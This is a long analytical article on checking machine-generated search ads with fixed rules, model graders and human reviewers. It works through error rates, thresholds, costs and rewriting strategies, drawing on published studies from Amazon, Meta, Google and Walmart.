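Independence is a poor assumption because some violations are hard for both methods. Imagine that half of the violations are explicit claims, of which the rules miss 20% and the grader 5%. The other half are implied claims, of which the rules miss all and the grader 35%. The overall rates are still 60% and 20%, but the combined checker misses

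0.5 × 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1.00 × 0.35 = 18%.

The result can also be better than independence predicts. Suppose instead that a fifth of the violations are headlines that are too long. The rules catch all of these, and the grader misses 60%. Among the other violations, the rules miss 75% and the grader misses 10%. The overall miss rates are again 60% and 20%, but the combined checker misses only 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.10 = 6%. An advertiser therefore can't work out the combined miss rate from the two separate rates. It has to run both checks on the same labelled ads and count the violations that both miss.

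The drawback of using both methods is that false rejections add up, because an acceptable ad has to pass two checks. If the rules wrongly reject 2% of acceptable ads and the grader 9%, and these errors are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.98 × 0.91 = 10.8%. The total would be 9% if the grader also rejected every acceptable ad that the rules reject, and 11% if the two never rejected the same acceptable ad.

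The table applies these rates to 10,000 generated ads with a violation rate of 3%, close to the 2.79% that Amazon's reviewers rejected. That makes 300 violations and 9,700 acceptable ads.

| Checker | Violations caught | Violations missed | Acceptable ads rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules alone | 120 | 180 | 194 | 38% |
| Grader alone | 240 | 60 | 873 | 22% |
| Either rejects, independent errors | 264 | 36 | 1,050 | 20% |
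| Either rejects, misses overlap completely | 240 | 60 | 1,050 | 19% |

Only about one in five rejected ads contains a violation. The grader causes most of the wrong rejections, and the rules add more. If the two methods make errors independently, adding the rules to the grader catches 24 more violations and rejects 177 more acceptable ads, or about seven for each extra violation. If the grader already catches every violation that the rules catch, the shop would lose the same 177 ads without catching any more violations.

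### Veto or referral

A fixed rule can either reject an ad, whatever the grader's verdict, or send it to the grader for a decision.

A character limit should be a veto. Google won't accept a headline with 31 characters, so a grader's opinion can't help. The ban on "free" works better as a referral, because the word only suggests that something may be wrong. The program can add the match to the grader's prompt and ask a narrow question:

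```
This headline contains the word "free".
Does it offer the customer something at no charge?
```

The grader would probably answer "yes" for "Free case with every pair" and "no" for "Hands-free calls on the move".

The result also depends on whether the grader checks ads that no rule flags. If only flagged ads go to the grader, the system rejects an ad only when it fails both checks. With the rates above and independent errors, this system would reject only about 17 of the 9,700 acceptable ads, and its precision would be about 85%. But it would catch only 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% of violations, because the grader would never receive the ones the rules miss, such as "Get a case at no extra cost".

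Having the grader read every ad that passes the vetoes is usually safer. Suppose exact rules, such as the character limit, catch 15% of violations without any false rejections, while word rules catch another 25% and cause all the rules' false rejections. If only the exact rules are vetoes and the grader decides the rest, the system misses 0.85 × 0.20 = 17% of violations and rejects 9% of acceptable ads. In 10,000 ads, it misses 15 more violations than if every rule were a veto, but keeps 177 more acceptable ads. This calculation ignores the possibility that the narrow question may also make the grader more accurate on flagged ads.

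Whether that is a good trade depends on the violation. A shop might accept the trade for a ban on mentioning gifts, since honouring a mistaken offer of a free case costs little. For a word that usually signals a false medical claim, the shop might keep the veto even though it blocks some harmless ads.

If the two results are averaged, an ad can fail one check and still pass. Peng and colleagues' system scores the hard and soft constraints 0 or 1 each and uses the average as the reward, so a response that is far too long but otherwise perfect gets 0.5. Partial credit may be useful in training, but an ad checker with a threshold of 0.5 would approve the overlong ad. Multiplying the scores would give 0, so failing either check would block the ad.

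### What happens when a check fails?

A check may produce no verdict because the grader times out, a program crashes, or the product record is missing. Publishing the ad anyway is called failing open, and holding it is called failing closed.

A Google search ad can run without a disclaimer that the law may require. An advertiser that needs certain wording in its ads, such as "18+ only" for a betting site, can enter it as a disclaimer of up to 90 characters. Google's *About text disclaimers for Search ads* guarantees that an approved disclaimer will appear in every search ad in the campaign, though large fonts and some languages can occasionally cut it short. But if Google disapproves the disclaimer, the ad can keep running with another description in its place.

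The advertiser can reduce this risk by pinning the same wording to the first description position. If the disclaimer is approved, it replaces the pinned line, so the wording doesn't appear twice. If the disclaimer fails, the pinned line appears instead. This won't help if Google objects to the wording itself, because it would probably disapprove the pinned copy too. Advertisers can add a disclaimer only after creating the ad, so a cautious advertiser would keep the campaign paused until Google approves both.

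A messaging restriction can block generated text that lacks required wording. One of Google's examples is "If promoting a discount, always include 'T&C apply'". A line that promotes a discount without those words won't run, but only if a model recognises the discount. A disclaimer, by contrast, applies to every ad in the campaign.

An advertiser's own rules can wrongly reject a headline or wrongly accept one, depending on small details in the code. If the battery life is missing from the headphones' record, the rule `h == record.battery_hours` rejects any headline that mentions hours, which is inconvenient but safe. A developer might stop these rejections by running the rule only when the record contains a figure, as in `if record.battery_hours:`. The headline "Up to 400 hours per charge" would then pass unchecked.

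One way to handle a failed check is to switch to the other method. When a program in Su and colleagues' system crashed and the model couldn't repair it within a set number of attempts (three by default), the system asked the model to judge the constraint directly. This caused four of the 18 false rejections. For ads, this fallback would give the model the counting tasks it does worst. Switching from the grader to fixed rules is also risky. With the error rates used above, a shop that relied on its fixed rules during a grader outage would miss 60% of violations instead of 12%.

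Holding new ads does less harm if an older ad that has passed every check can run in the meantime. The program should also record "no verdict" separately from "accept". Otherwise, a grader that has stopped working will look like a sudden improvement in the ads.

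## What does combined checking cost in missed violations, false rejections and money?

Liu and colleagues at Amazon ran the most detailed public test of a combined checker on generated ads. They compared the verdicts of their checker, AutoEval-Main, with those of human reviewers on 150,000 headlines and descriptions. The verdicts matched on 89.57% of the ads, and the checker cost about a two-hundredth as much as human review. But the reviewers had accepted 97.21% of the ads, so accepting every ad, at no cost, would have matched their verdicts more often.

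### Amazon's test on 150,000 ads

Amazon's ad generator, MarketingFM, writes 12 headlines and 3 descriptions for each search keyword. AutoEval-Main first applies three kinds of fixed rule. A safety rule rejects offensive language, a sales rule rejects words such as "discounts" and "clearance", and a diversity rule requires some variety among the ads for the same keyword.

The model grader then uses the keyword and data about matching products to score each remaining ad from 0 to 5 on relevance and generalization. The relevance score measures how well the ad fits the search. The generalization score is low if the ad is too narrow or too vague. For example, someone searching for "birthday gifts" may not be shopping for a child, so "Birthday gifts for kids" should score badly. The checker accepts an ad only if both scores reach their thresholds. Thresholds of 2 for relevance and 3 for generalization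 agreed best with people's judgments.

The reviewers judged the same 15 lines for each of 10,000 keywords and rejected 2.79% of them. They accepted another 8.90% that AutoEval-Main rejected, and they rejected 1.53% that it accepted. Since all these percentages describe the same 150,000 ads, they give the full result:

| | AutoEval-Main rejects | AutoEval-Main accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject | 1,890 | 2,295 (missed violations) | 4,185 |
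| Reviewers accept | 13,350 (false rejections) | 132,465 | 145,815 |
| Total | 15,240 | 134,760 | 150,000 |

A violation here is any ad the reviewers rejected, even if it was only irrelevant to the search. AutoEval-Main caught 1,890 of 4,185 violations (45% recall), but about seven of every eight ads it rejected were acceptable (12% precision). Rejecting the same number of ads at random would have caught only 10% of the violations. Violations made up 1.70% of the ads AutoEval-Main accepted, down from 2.79% of all ads.

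Missed violations made up 1.53% of all ads, and wrongly rejected ads made up 8.90%. The paper calls these figures the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR), treating acceptance as the positive result, but those terms don't usually mean shares of all ads. The missed violations were 55% of all violations.

Google's ads safety staff use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts what chance alone would produce:

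kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Two checkers that rejected 2.79% and 10.16% of ads at random would agree 87.6% of the time, so Amazon's kappa is (0.896 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876), or about 0.16. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, write that people generally consider a kappa above 0.4 acceptable.

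### Mistakes in the human labels

These figures assume that the reviewers were right. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of the reviewers' decisions and found mistakes in 29% of the rejections and 3% of the acceptances. They took the combined error rate of 3.71% as evidence that the decisions were trustworthy, but that rate is larger than the share of ads the reviewers rejected.

If the audit's results hold for all 150,000 ads, the reviewers wrongly accepted about 4,400 ads and wrongly rejected about 1,200. The true base rate of violations would then be about 4.9%, and the reviewers would have caught only 40% of them. This estimate is rough because the 3% figure is rounded and comes from a sample of unstated size.

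AutoEval-Main's true performance could therefore be much better or worse than the published comparison suggests. If it rejected every ad that the reviewers had wrongly accepted, and all the rejections it shared with the reviewers were correct, its precision would be 41% and its recall 85%. If it rejected none of those wrongly accepted ads and repeated as many of the reviewers' wrong rejections as possible, its precision would be 4% and its recall 9%. An advertiser could narrow this range by asking experts to judge a few hundred ads on which the grader and the reviewers disagreed, plus a smaller sample on which they agreed.

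### What did the rules and the grader contribute?

Amazon tested the rules and the grader together but published no results for the rules alone. The reviewers' reasons for rejecting ads suggest the rules caught few violations. Mentions of sales made up 7.11% of rejections, or about 300 ads. Even if the sales rule caught all of them, they would be only 16% of the violations AutoEval-Main caught. The reviewers found no safety problems, so the safety rule had no violations to catch.

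The diversity rule may have raised the number of false rejections. Reviewers had no category for near-duplicate ads, so any acceptable ad the rule rejected for being too similar to another would count as a false rejection.

Amazon's list of criteria also has no entry for overclaiming (exaggerated or unsupported claims), although it accounted for 13.92% of human rejections, about 580 ads. The grading prompt has a place for rejection reasons, which may have included exaggeration, but the grader did not score it separately. An ad promising "The last headphones you'll ever need" could score 5 for both relevance and generalization. The 45% recall is therefore weak evidence of how well the system catches misleading claims.

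### Meta's test on misleading ads

Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, tested model graders on misleading ads at Meta. One model summarizes the ad and its landing page separately. A second model reads only the summaries and decides whether the page delivers what the ad promised. The researchers trained the second model on labelled summaries, then trained the first by rewarding summaries that led to the right verdict. They tested the system on about 2,000 ads whose labels specialists had corrected.

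| Grader | Misleading ads missed | Acceptable ads rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with the policy in its prompt | 3.3% | 47.6% |
| One model trained on labelled ads | 6.6% | 26.1% |
| Two models trained together | 6.7% | 19.5% |

The untrained model caught nearly every misleading ad but rejected almost half of the acceptable ones. Training more than halved the false rejections but doubled the share of misleading ads missed. Ahmed and colleagues chose their main measure to reflect how well each system recognised acceptable ads, because false rejections block legitimate advertisers.

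The reported precision for misleading ads was 94%, but an advertiser should not expect that on its own ads. The precision and recall imply that about 77% of the test ads were misleading, after the researchers weighted them to reflect real-world prevalence. That prevalence is presumably for ads that other systems had already found suspicious. If 3% of ads were misleading, the same error rates would give a precision of 13%, close to Amazon's.

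The test also covered only one kind of misleading ad. The grader's prompt defined a link as misleading only if the landing page was unrelated to the ad's topic, offer or intent. A headphone ad with an invented battery life would pass if it linked to a page about the right headphones.

A version of the system trained without real violations did almost as well as the full one, missing 6.4% of misleading ads and rejecting 22.0% of acceptable ones. A model created violations for its training by rewriting the summaries of acceptable ads. An advertiser with a new policy could use this method before collecting any real violations.

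### Where should the threshold be?

Liu and colleagues tested six versions of Amazon's grader on the same ads. The first received only the keyword and the ad, and the second also received product data. The other four also used the generalization score, with different thresholds. The recall and precision figures below are calculated from the published error shares.

| Grader | Missed violations (share of all ads) | False rejections (share of all ads) | Recall | Precision |
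|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword only | 1.53% | 35.42% | 45% | 3% |
| With product data | 1.55% | 18.61% | 44% | 6% |
| Relevance 2, generalization 3 | 1.53% | 8.90% | 45% | 12% |
| Relevance 3, generalization 3 | 1.41% | 15.25% | 49% | 8% |
| Relevance 4, generalization 2 | 1.03% | 34.43% | 63% | 5% |
| Relevance 4, generalization 3 | 0.97% | 35.27% | 65% | 5% |

Giving the grader product data nearly halved false rejections, and adding the generalization score halved them again. Neither change had much effect on recall.

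Raising the relevance threshold is a much worse tradeoff. Compared with the setting that agreed best with people, the strictest setting stops extra violations equal to 0.56% of all ads but rejects extra acceptable ads equal to 26.37% of all ads, or about 47 acceptable ads for each extra violation stopped.

Rejecting ads at random would be only slightly worse. The ads that pass the lenient setting include about 58 acceptable ads for every violation, so rejecting some of them at random would lose about 58 good ads for each violation stopped. The grader's middle scores therefore contain little information about which ads the reviewers would reject. Liu and colleagues noticed the same problem and described the relevance scores between 2 and 4 as imprecise.

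The strict setting is worth using if a missed violation costs more than 47 times as much as a false rejection. The cost of a false rejection depends on what happens to the rejected ad. If the generator can write and check an equally good replacement for a tenth of a cent, stopping one more violation costs about 5 cents. Many violations cost more than that, even if they only waste a click. To get 15 acceptable lines, the generator would have to write about 24 at the strict setting, compared with 17 at the lenient one.

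The cost is higher if the advertiser uses a generic template instead. In Amazon's live test on 10,000 keywords, ads written for a particular keyword received 8% more clicks on mobile and 9% more on desktop than template ads. If losing a good ad costs $1 in profit, stopping each extra violation costs $47. That is too much to pay to avoid an irrelevant headline, but it could be reasonable for a false medical claim. A grader asked specifically about medical claims would probably catch more false ones for the same money than a stricter relevance score.

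### Preventing violations with better product data

Amazon reduced violations much more by improving the data it gave the generator. In its first test, on about 3,000 keywords, the system searched for products similar in meaning to the keyword, and reviewers rejected 15% of the results. Amazon then switched to products that its website showed for that search, and the rejection rate in the next test was 2.79%.

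The two figures may not be directly comparable. The first appears to count keywords, with a further 19% "accepted but mixed", while the second counts individual ads. Amazon had also changed its prompts in the meantime. During generation, it scored headlines for relevance and replaced any that scored below 4. About a quarter of the raw ads scored that low. If the reviewers saw only ads that had passed this filter, part of the improvement came from the filter.

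Better data probably explains much of the fall, because the irrelevant products had caused most of the original rejections. It also prevents violations without losing good ads, whereas AutoEval-Main rejected seven good ads for each violation it caught.

### Updating the grading prompt

A grading prompt can become outdated as products and policies change. Amazon's second system, AutoEval-Update, helps people revise it in five steps:

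1. Software selects a sample of keywords and their ads. In Amazon's example, it selects 1,000 keywords from a daily list of 20 million.
2. AutoEval-Main grades the sample.
3. People review the same ads.
4. A "critic", a more advanced model than the one that writes the ads, looks for reasons why the two sets of verdicts differ.
5. The critic proposes a new prompt, including new criteria and thresholds.

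The cycle repeats until the results reach a target or stop improving, and an expert reviews the final version. In one case, the critic proposed replacing the original criteria with six scores. One of them, accuracy, measured whether the ad avoided exaggerated claims, which the original criteria did not cover.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways to choose the sample. Random sampling gives every keyword the same chance of being chosen. Uncertainty sampling picks ads on which the grader reported low confidence, and diversity sampling covers a range of product categories and click rates. They also compared thresholds that the critic proposed with thresholds that experts chose. The published error shares are all multiples of 1/174, so the test set probably contained 174 ads. The table converts the shares to counts.

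| Prompt | Missed violations | False rejections | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 19 | 55 |
| Updated, uncertainty sample | 31 | 18 | 49 |
| Updated, diversity sample | 23 | 39 | 62 |
| Updated, random sample, critic's thresholds | 46 | 38 | 84 |
| Updated, random sample, experts' thresholds for recall | 25 | 27 | 52 |
| Updated, random sample, experts' balanced thresholds | 34 | 15 | 49 |
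| Updated, random sample, experts' thresholds for precision | 40 | 10 | 50 |

In several rows of the paper's results, the accuracy and error shares do not add up to 100%, so the totals above come from the errors alone. The paper also states that every sampling method improved on the original prompt, but the diversity sample led to more errors. The best updated prompts made only six fewer errors than the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

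The choice of threshold made a larger difference. The grader was wrong on 84 of 174 ads with the critic's thresholds and on about 50 with the experts'. The critic probably did badly because the right threshold depends on the scores the grader gives. In the main test, raising the relevance threshold from 3 to 4 increased the share of ads rejected from 17% to 37%, which nobody could have predicted from the wording of the prompt. Liu and colleagues recommend running the grader on a labelled validation set and choosing the threshold from the results. Ordinary code can choose it by trying every threshold and counting the errors.

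The validation set should also resemble the ads the checker will process. At least 46 of the 174 test ads (26%) were violations, compared with 2.79% in the main test. A threshold that minimises errors on a set with so many violations will probably reject too many ads in normal use. The prompt from the diversity sample, for instance, rejected at least 30% of the acceptable test ads.

### What does it cost to check a million ads?

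The cheapest order is usually fixed rules first, a model grader second and people last. The average cost of an ad is then:

```
cost per ad = price of running the rules
  + share of ads that reach the grader × price of a grader call
  + share of ads that people read      × price of a human review
  + share of ads wrongly accepted      × cost of a missed violation
  + share of ads wrongly rejected      × cost of a false rejection
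```

Suppose the grading prompt has 2,000 tokens, including the policy, examples, product data and ad, and the reply has 100. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Grading one ad would therefore cost $0.00025, and grading a million would cost $250. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, costs 20 times as much, or $5,000 per million ads. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price as Sonnet.

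Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait and less for repeated text, such as a policy that appears in every prompt. Long reasoning raises the cost because output tokens are five times as expensive as input tokens. If Haiku wrote 1,000 tokens per ad instead of 100, the cost per million ads would rise from $250 to $700.

Human review is far more expensive. A reviewer who earns $24 an hour and takes 15 seconds per ad costs 10 cents an ad. Review software may add to this, and in AWS's examples for *Amazon Augmented AI* it costs 2 or 3 cents per image or document page, before wages. The table assumes that human review costs 12 cents per ad in total and that the small model rejects 10.16% of ads, as AutoEval-Main did. In the last row, the stronger model rechecks the rejected ads and settles four-fifths of them.

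| Who checks a million ads | Models | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read every ad | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Small model only | $250 | $0 | $250 |
| Small model, then people read its rejections | $250 | $12,192 | $12,442 |
| Small model, then stronger model, then people | $758 | $2,438 | $3,196 |

At these prices, the small model is 480 times cheaper than human review, so Amazon's 200-fold saving is plausible. Amazon also reported that AutoEval-Main was 42 times faster. But these savings apply only if the checker replaces people completely; if people read every rejected ad, the saving is about tenfold, and nearly all the remaining cost is wages. Spending $508 on the stronger model saves almost $10,000 in human review.

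Running the fixed rules first saves little money on finished ads. If the rules reject 1% of the ads, they save $2.50 in calls to the small model. They save more on first drafts, since most of Amazon's early headlines were too long.

Missed violations can easily cost more than the checking. At Amazon's rate, the small model would wrongly accept 15,300 of a million ads. Having people review its rejections wouldn't catch these violations, because the model accepted them. If each cost the advertiser $1, the total would be $15,300. Using the stronger model for every ad would cost an extra $4,750. If this raised recall from 45% to 60%, it would stop about 4,200 more violations at $1.13 each, which would be worth paying for most violations of advertising law.

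An advertiser can also use the small model's confidence to decide which ads the stronger model should check. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) describes this method, called a model cascade. The small model gives each verdict a score, such as the probability it assigned to its answer. If the score reaches a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the program sends the ad to the stronger model. A lower threshold saves money because fewer ads go to the stronger model.

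The paper gives the example of a system that guarantees the same answer as the expensive model 90% of the time, at half the cost. That guarantee would be nearly worthless for ads, because if the expensive model rejects 3% of them, a system that accepts every ad matches it 97% of the time. An advertiser should instead require the cascade to catch a given share of the ads that the expensive model would reject.

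### How Google and TikTok reduced the number of model calls

In 2024, running large models on every ad was still too expensive for Google. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reviewed only a small sample and applied the verdicts to similar ads. From 400 million image ads collected over 30 days, the system picked out images that resembled known violations, came from advertisers with previous violations or scored highly on an older model. It then removed duplicates and chose a varied sample from each group of similar images. This left about 400,000 images, or 0.1% of the original set, for the large model to review.

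When the model found a violation, the system gave the same label to near-identical images, which doubled the number of ads it labelled as violations. The system found about twice as many violations as an older model, with higher precision. On the one policy Google tested, which restricts sexual content, the system helped remove more than 15% of the views that violating image ads received. An image that didn't resemble anything suspicious could still go unreviewed.

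At the price in the worked example, a small model could now check 400 million text ads for $100,000. Images would cost more because they use more tokens. But checking every possible match between an ad and a search is still far too expensive. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that screens about 100 billion such pairs a day. Checking that many with the small model would cost $25 million a day at the same price.

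The system looks for ads that are acceptable alone but offensive next to a particular search, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" beside a search for an eight-year-old's graduation dress. A large model labels examples to train a much smaller one, which makes the live decisions within milliseconds. In a live test judged by another large model rather than by people, the system reduced offensive pairs by more than 80% compared with the older filter, at the same false positive rate.

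*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that also uses people for the hardest cases. Software compares each image with written descriptions of what a policy does and doesn't cover. It decides clear cases automatically and sends unclear ones to a large model, which refers them to people if its confidence is low. On tobacco images, the system found about a third more violations than an existing model, with slightly higher precision (90.8% compared with 89.1%).

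TikTok uses a similar method for videos. In *Filter-And-Refine*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a filter that compares new videos with a collection of known risky ones and clears 97.5% of the new videos. The large model checks only the rest, which reduces computing costs to 1.5% of what they would be if it checked every video. The researchers acknowledge that the filter can miss violations, which then never reach the large model.

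Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts 8.3 billion ads that the company blocked or removed in 2025, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. Because these figures cover only ads that Google caught, they can't be used to calculate recall (the share of all violations that were caught) or the number of violations missed.

Google also reports that incorrect suspensions of advertisers fell by 80% in 2025. The advertiser profiles that Wallace and colleagues tested in 2024 reduced wrongly flagged advertisers by 65%, with about the same recall. Neither source gives the number of errors that remained. Google's reviews have also become faster, and by the end of 2025 the company was reviewing most new responsive search ads instantly, according to its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*.

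### Which ads should people read?

People have to read some of the ads a checker accepted to estimate how many violations it misses. Suppose 1.70% of accepted ads break policy, as at Amazon. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 17 violations, and the advertiser could conclude that the true rate was probably between 0.9% and 2.5%. Reading a separate sample of rejected ads shows how many of the rejections were wrong. Kumar and colleagues took training and test examples from both accepted and rejected ads, because ads that had already reached the public would include few of the violations that existing filters caught.

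Random samples improve the grader inefficiently because most of the ads in them are easy to judge. Krause and Chang describe a method that Google uses to find harder ones. A model first labels a large set of ads, for example as clickbait or acceptable. Software then groups similar ads and looks for pairs that are nearly alike but have different labels. One or both labels may be wrong, so experts judge both ads. The researchers use some of the experts' answers to train the model and the rest to test it, then repeat the process.

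With this method, 250 to 450 expert labels were more useful than about 100,000 labels from less expert workers. A model with 3.25 billion parameters improved its agreement with experts from a kappa of 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier of two tasks, and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. A model with 1.8 billion parameters hardly improved on either. The method reliably beat the larger set only when the experts agreed with each other at a kappa above about 0.8.

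This method is much cheaper than reviewing a sample as large as Amazon's every day. Amazon's sample of 1,000 keywords would contain 15,000 lines and cost $1,800 to review at 12 cents a line, or $54,000 a month if repeated daily. Even if two experts each spent five minutes on each of 450 ads and earned $60 an hour, the labels would cost $4,500 once. But a sample of difficult ads can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because it is chosen to include more of the cases that the grader is likely to get wrong.

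People also become less reliable when almost every ad they read is acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that reviewers struggled to stay focused and consistent, which may also explain why Amazon's reviewers accepted so many bad ads. Google's team periodically tested reviewers on ads with obvious answers and kept labels only from those who scored well. It settled disagreements between reviewers by majority vote and asked experts to recheck labels that contradicted a model's high-confidence prediction.

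## How are rejected ads corrected?

When a check rejects an ad, the advertiser's program can discard it and have the generator write another, repair it with code, have a model rewrite it, or send it to a person. The examples in the table are for the Pell 3 headphones, which resist splashes but not immersion.

| Response | When it works well | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard and draw another | Most drafts pass | A headline that doesn't fit the search | Repeated attempts can get a bad ad past the grader |
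| Repair with code | The fault has one correct fix | Replacing a wrong price with the one in the product record | The edit can change the meaning |
| Rewrite with the reason for rejection | The ad has one fault and is otherwise good | "Waterproof headphones" becomes "Splash-resistant headphones" | The rewrite can introduce a new fault |
| Send to a person | The answer depends on evidence or judgment | "Our best-selling headphones", with no sales figures in the record | Cost and delay |

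Only a person is likely to notice when a checker has wrongly rejected an ad. About seven of every eight ads that Amazon's checker rejected were acceptable, so a program that rewrites every rejected ad may mostly change ads that were already acceptable.

### Drawing another candidate

Discarding a rejected ad and generating another is often the cheapest response, even when most drafts fail, because a small model can write a headline for a fraction of a cent. If a share *p* of drafts passes, the generator writes an average of 1/*p* drafts for each accepted ad, or 1.03 at a pass rate of 97% and 2.4 at 41%. Liu and colleagues at Amazon replaced headlines that had low relevance scores. They also discarded and regenerated any headline without a call to action, such as "Buy Now".

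Generating another draft doesn't help if every draft fails for the same reason. A 28-character keyword, for example, leaves only two characters for anything else in a 30-character headline.

Allowing unlimited attempts can also let through ads that break policy. Suppose that 90% of the drafts for one product break policy, and that the grader misses 20% of violations and wrongly rejects 9% of acceptable ads. Of every 1,000 drafts, 180 bad ones and 91 good ones would pass. If the program keeps generating drafts until one passes, the ad it publishes has a 66% chance of breaking policy. For a product with only 3% bad drafts, the chance would be 0.7%. The program should therefore stop after a few failures in a row, since the prompt or the product data may be at fault.

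### Repairing with code

*LLM-driven Constrained Copy Generation through Iterative Refinement* (Vasudevan, Akhavizadegan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Walmart that writes short banner messages for the retailer's website. Before checking a message, the system uses code to enforce the house style without a model call. The code changes "and" to "&", deletes the comma before the last item in a list, and removes the punctuation at the end of a single sentence.

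Code that replaces "and" with "&" will turn "Brand new" into "Br& new" if it ignores word boundaries. Deleting words to save space is riskier. Cutting "up to" from "Now with up to 30 hours per charge" shortens the headline from 34 characters to 28, but changes the claim from a maximum of 30 hours to 30 hours on every charge.

### Amazon's 30-character headlines

Code can easily detect that a headline is too long, but shortening it without changing the claim usually takes a model. Amazon first kept trying until the headlines fitted, which could take up to ten attempts.

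Liu and colleagues replaced this with two model calls. In the first, the model writes twice as many headlines and descriptions as Amazon needs. In the second, it receives all of them with the full instructions and writes shorter versions. The researchers tell it in this second prompt that the earlier text did not meet all the requirements and that it should fix the problems.

The spare lines matter because some of the shortened ones may still be too long. Suppose the advertiser needs 12 headlines and each shortened headline independently has a 70% chance of fitting. If the model shortens only 12, the chance that all fit is 0.7^12, or about 1%. If it shortens 24, the chance that at least 12 fit is about 99%. Code can then discard any that are too long.

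Amazon used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Newer models are much better at correcting length. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts of an exact number of words that included required words or phrases. After each failure, code reported how many words to add or delete and which required words were missing. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 99.6% of the texts and Claude Opus 5 on 99.0%, but Qwen3 8B on only 9.6%. Staying under a limit is easier than hitting an exact length, though Google limits characters, not words.

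### Rewrite or start again?

Rewriting a rejected ad keeps its good parts, but a model that sees its failed attempt may copy the bad parts too. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested this with small models on programming tasks. After a failure, each model received the original task again, either alone or with its failed program and the test results. With up to eight retries, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the tasks by starting again and 68.8% by repairing its own work. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was not significant.

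When the models saw their failed programs, 33–68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when they started over. Showing them the real test results helped no more than telling them only that the program was wrong. About half of the improvement from retrying came in the first two attempts.

Asking a model to reconsider its answer without new information is even less promising. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and colleagues at Amazon asked models and people to review their own answers. On multiple-choice maths questions, the models did about as well as if they had answered again. When models reviewed their estimates of film reviews' star ratings, their errors grew by 5–29%, while people's errors shrank by 18% on average. A rewriting prompt should therefore include the reason for the rejection and any facts the model needs,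 such as the correct entry from the product record.

The program should also stop when the model repeats itself. In Jiang and colleagues' length tests, 85% of the failed runs contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft, and runs with more repeats in the first four revisions were much less likely to succeed later. Deleting the earlier exchanges from the prompt made two small models much more likely to write something new, but raised their final success rates by only 5 and 11 percentage points. Code can detect an exact repeat by comparing drafts, then discard the ad or send it to a person.

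### Why every rewrite must pass every check again

Suppose a grader rejects the headline "Waterproof wireless headphones" as inaccurate. The headline has 30 characters, the most Google allows. A model changes it to "Splash-resistant wireless headphones", which is accurate but has 36 characters. If the program repeats only the accuracy check, it will approve a headline that Google won't accept. A second rewrite, "Splash-resistant headphones", has 27 characters and passes both checks.

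A rewrite can also add a claim. The ad system that Wang and colleagues built at Sony grades Japanese headlines for faithfulness, fluency and attractiveness, then revises those with low scores. It sensibly changed "sure-win exam preparation" to "reliable exam preparation" (in translation). But it changed "Guidance from professional home tutors" to "High-quality guidance from professional home tutors", and "Opportunity to aim for a debut" to "Opportunities for a successful debut". "High-quality" may be puffery, but "successful" suggests an outcome that the original didn't promise.

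Another revision replaced "Fastest qualification with ISA courses" with "Achieve qualification in two weeks with ISA courses". This removes the comparison with other courses but adds a specific claim about time that the advertiser needs different evidence to support.

The best evidence for repeating every check comes from a test at Walmart, in which a model grader rejected 122 messages because they didn't suit the intended group of customers. After one round of corrections, all 122 passed that check, but 65 failed another: 21 failed on length, 21 on tone, and 23 on whether they conveyed the benefit of the service. If Walmart had repeated only the original check, more than half of the messages it approved would have been faulty. Walmart's system stops at the first failed check, so some of these faults may have been in the original messages rather than introduced by the rewrites.

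Google also automatically repeats the whole review when an advertiser edits an ad, and the ad can't run until it passes, according to Google's *Fix a disapproved ad or appeal a policy decision*. Even if an advertiser wins an appeal under one policy, another policy can still restrict the ad.

An advertiser that checks how lines combine should also repeat those checks whenever a line changes.

### Walmart's iterative refinement

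Walmart's system has a model write 10–20 messages at a time and tidies each one with code. It then runs several checks in an order that depends on the campaign. When a message fails a check, the system skips the rest, turns the reason for the failure into a specific instruction, and sends the message and instruction back to the same model. The new version goes through the same process. Walmart usually allows one or two rewrites before discarding the message.

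Ordinary code checks simple constraints such as length. Model graders check harder ones, including tone of voice and whether a message suits its audience. Other constraints include required keywords, banned words and preferred terms. Some checks apply to the header and subheader separately, while the coherence check applies to both together. Messages that pass every automatic check go to copywriters and legal staff. Walmart uses their objections to improve the graders and the rewriting prompts.

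Vasudevan and colleagues tested the system on three campaigns. Campaign A had a single line about one service, B had a header and subheader about one service, and C promoted several services to a particular group of customers. The table's last column is calculated from the published success rates.

| Campaign | Messages | First drafts that passed | Passed after rewriting | Failed drafts rescued |
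|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, free delivery | 100 | 41.0% | 65.0% | 41% |
| A, free shipping | 100 | 34.0% | 56.0% | 33% |
| B, free delivery | 180 | 46.1% | 78.3% | 60% |
| B, free shipping | 220 | 30.5% | 66.4% | 52% |
| C, several services | 437 | 41.2% | 57.4% | 28% |

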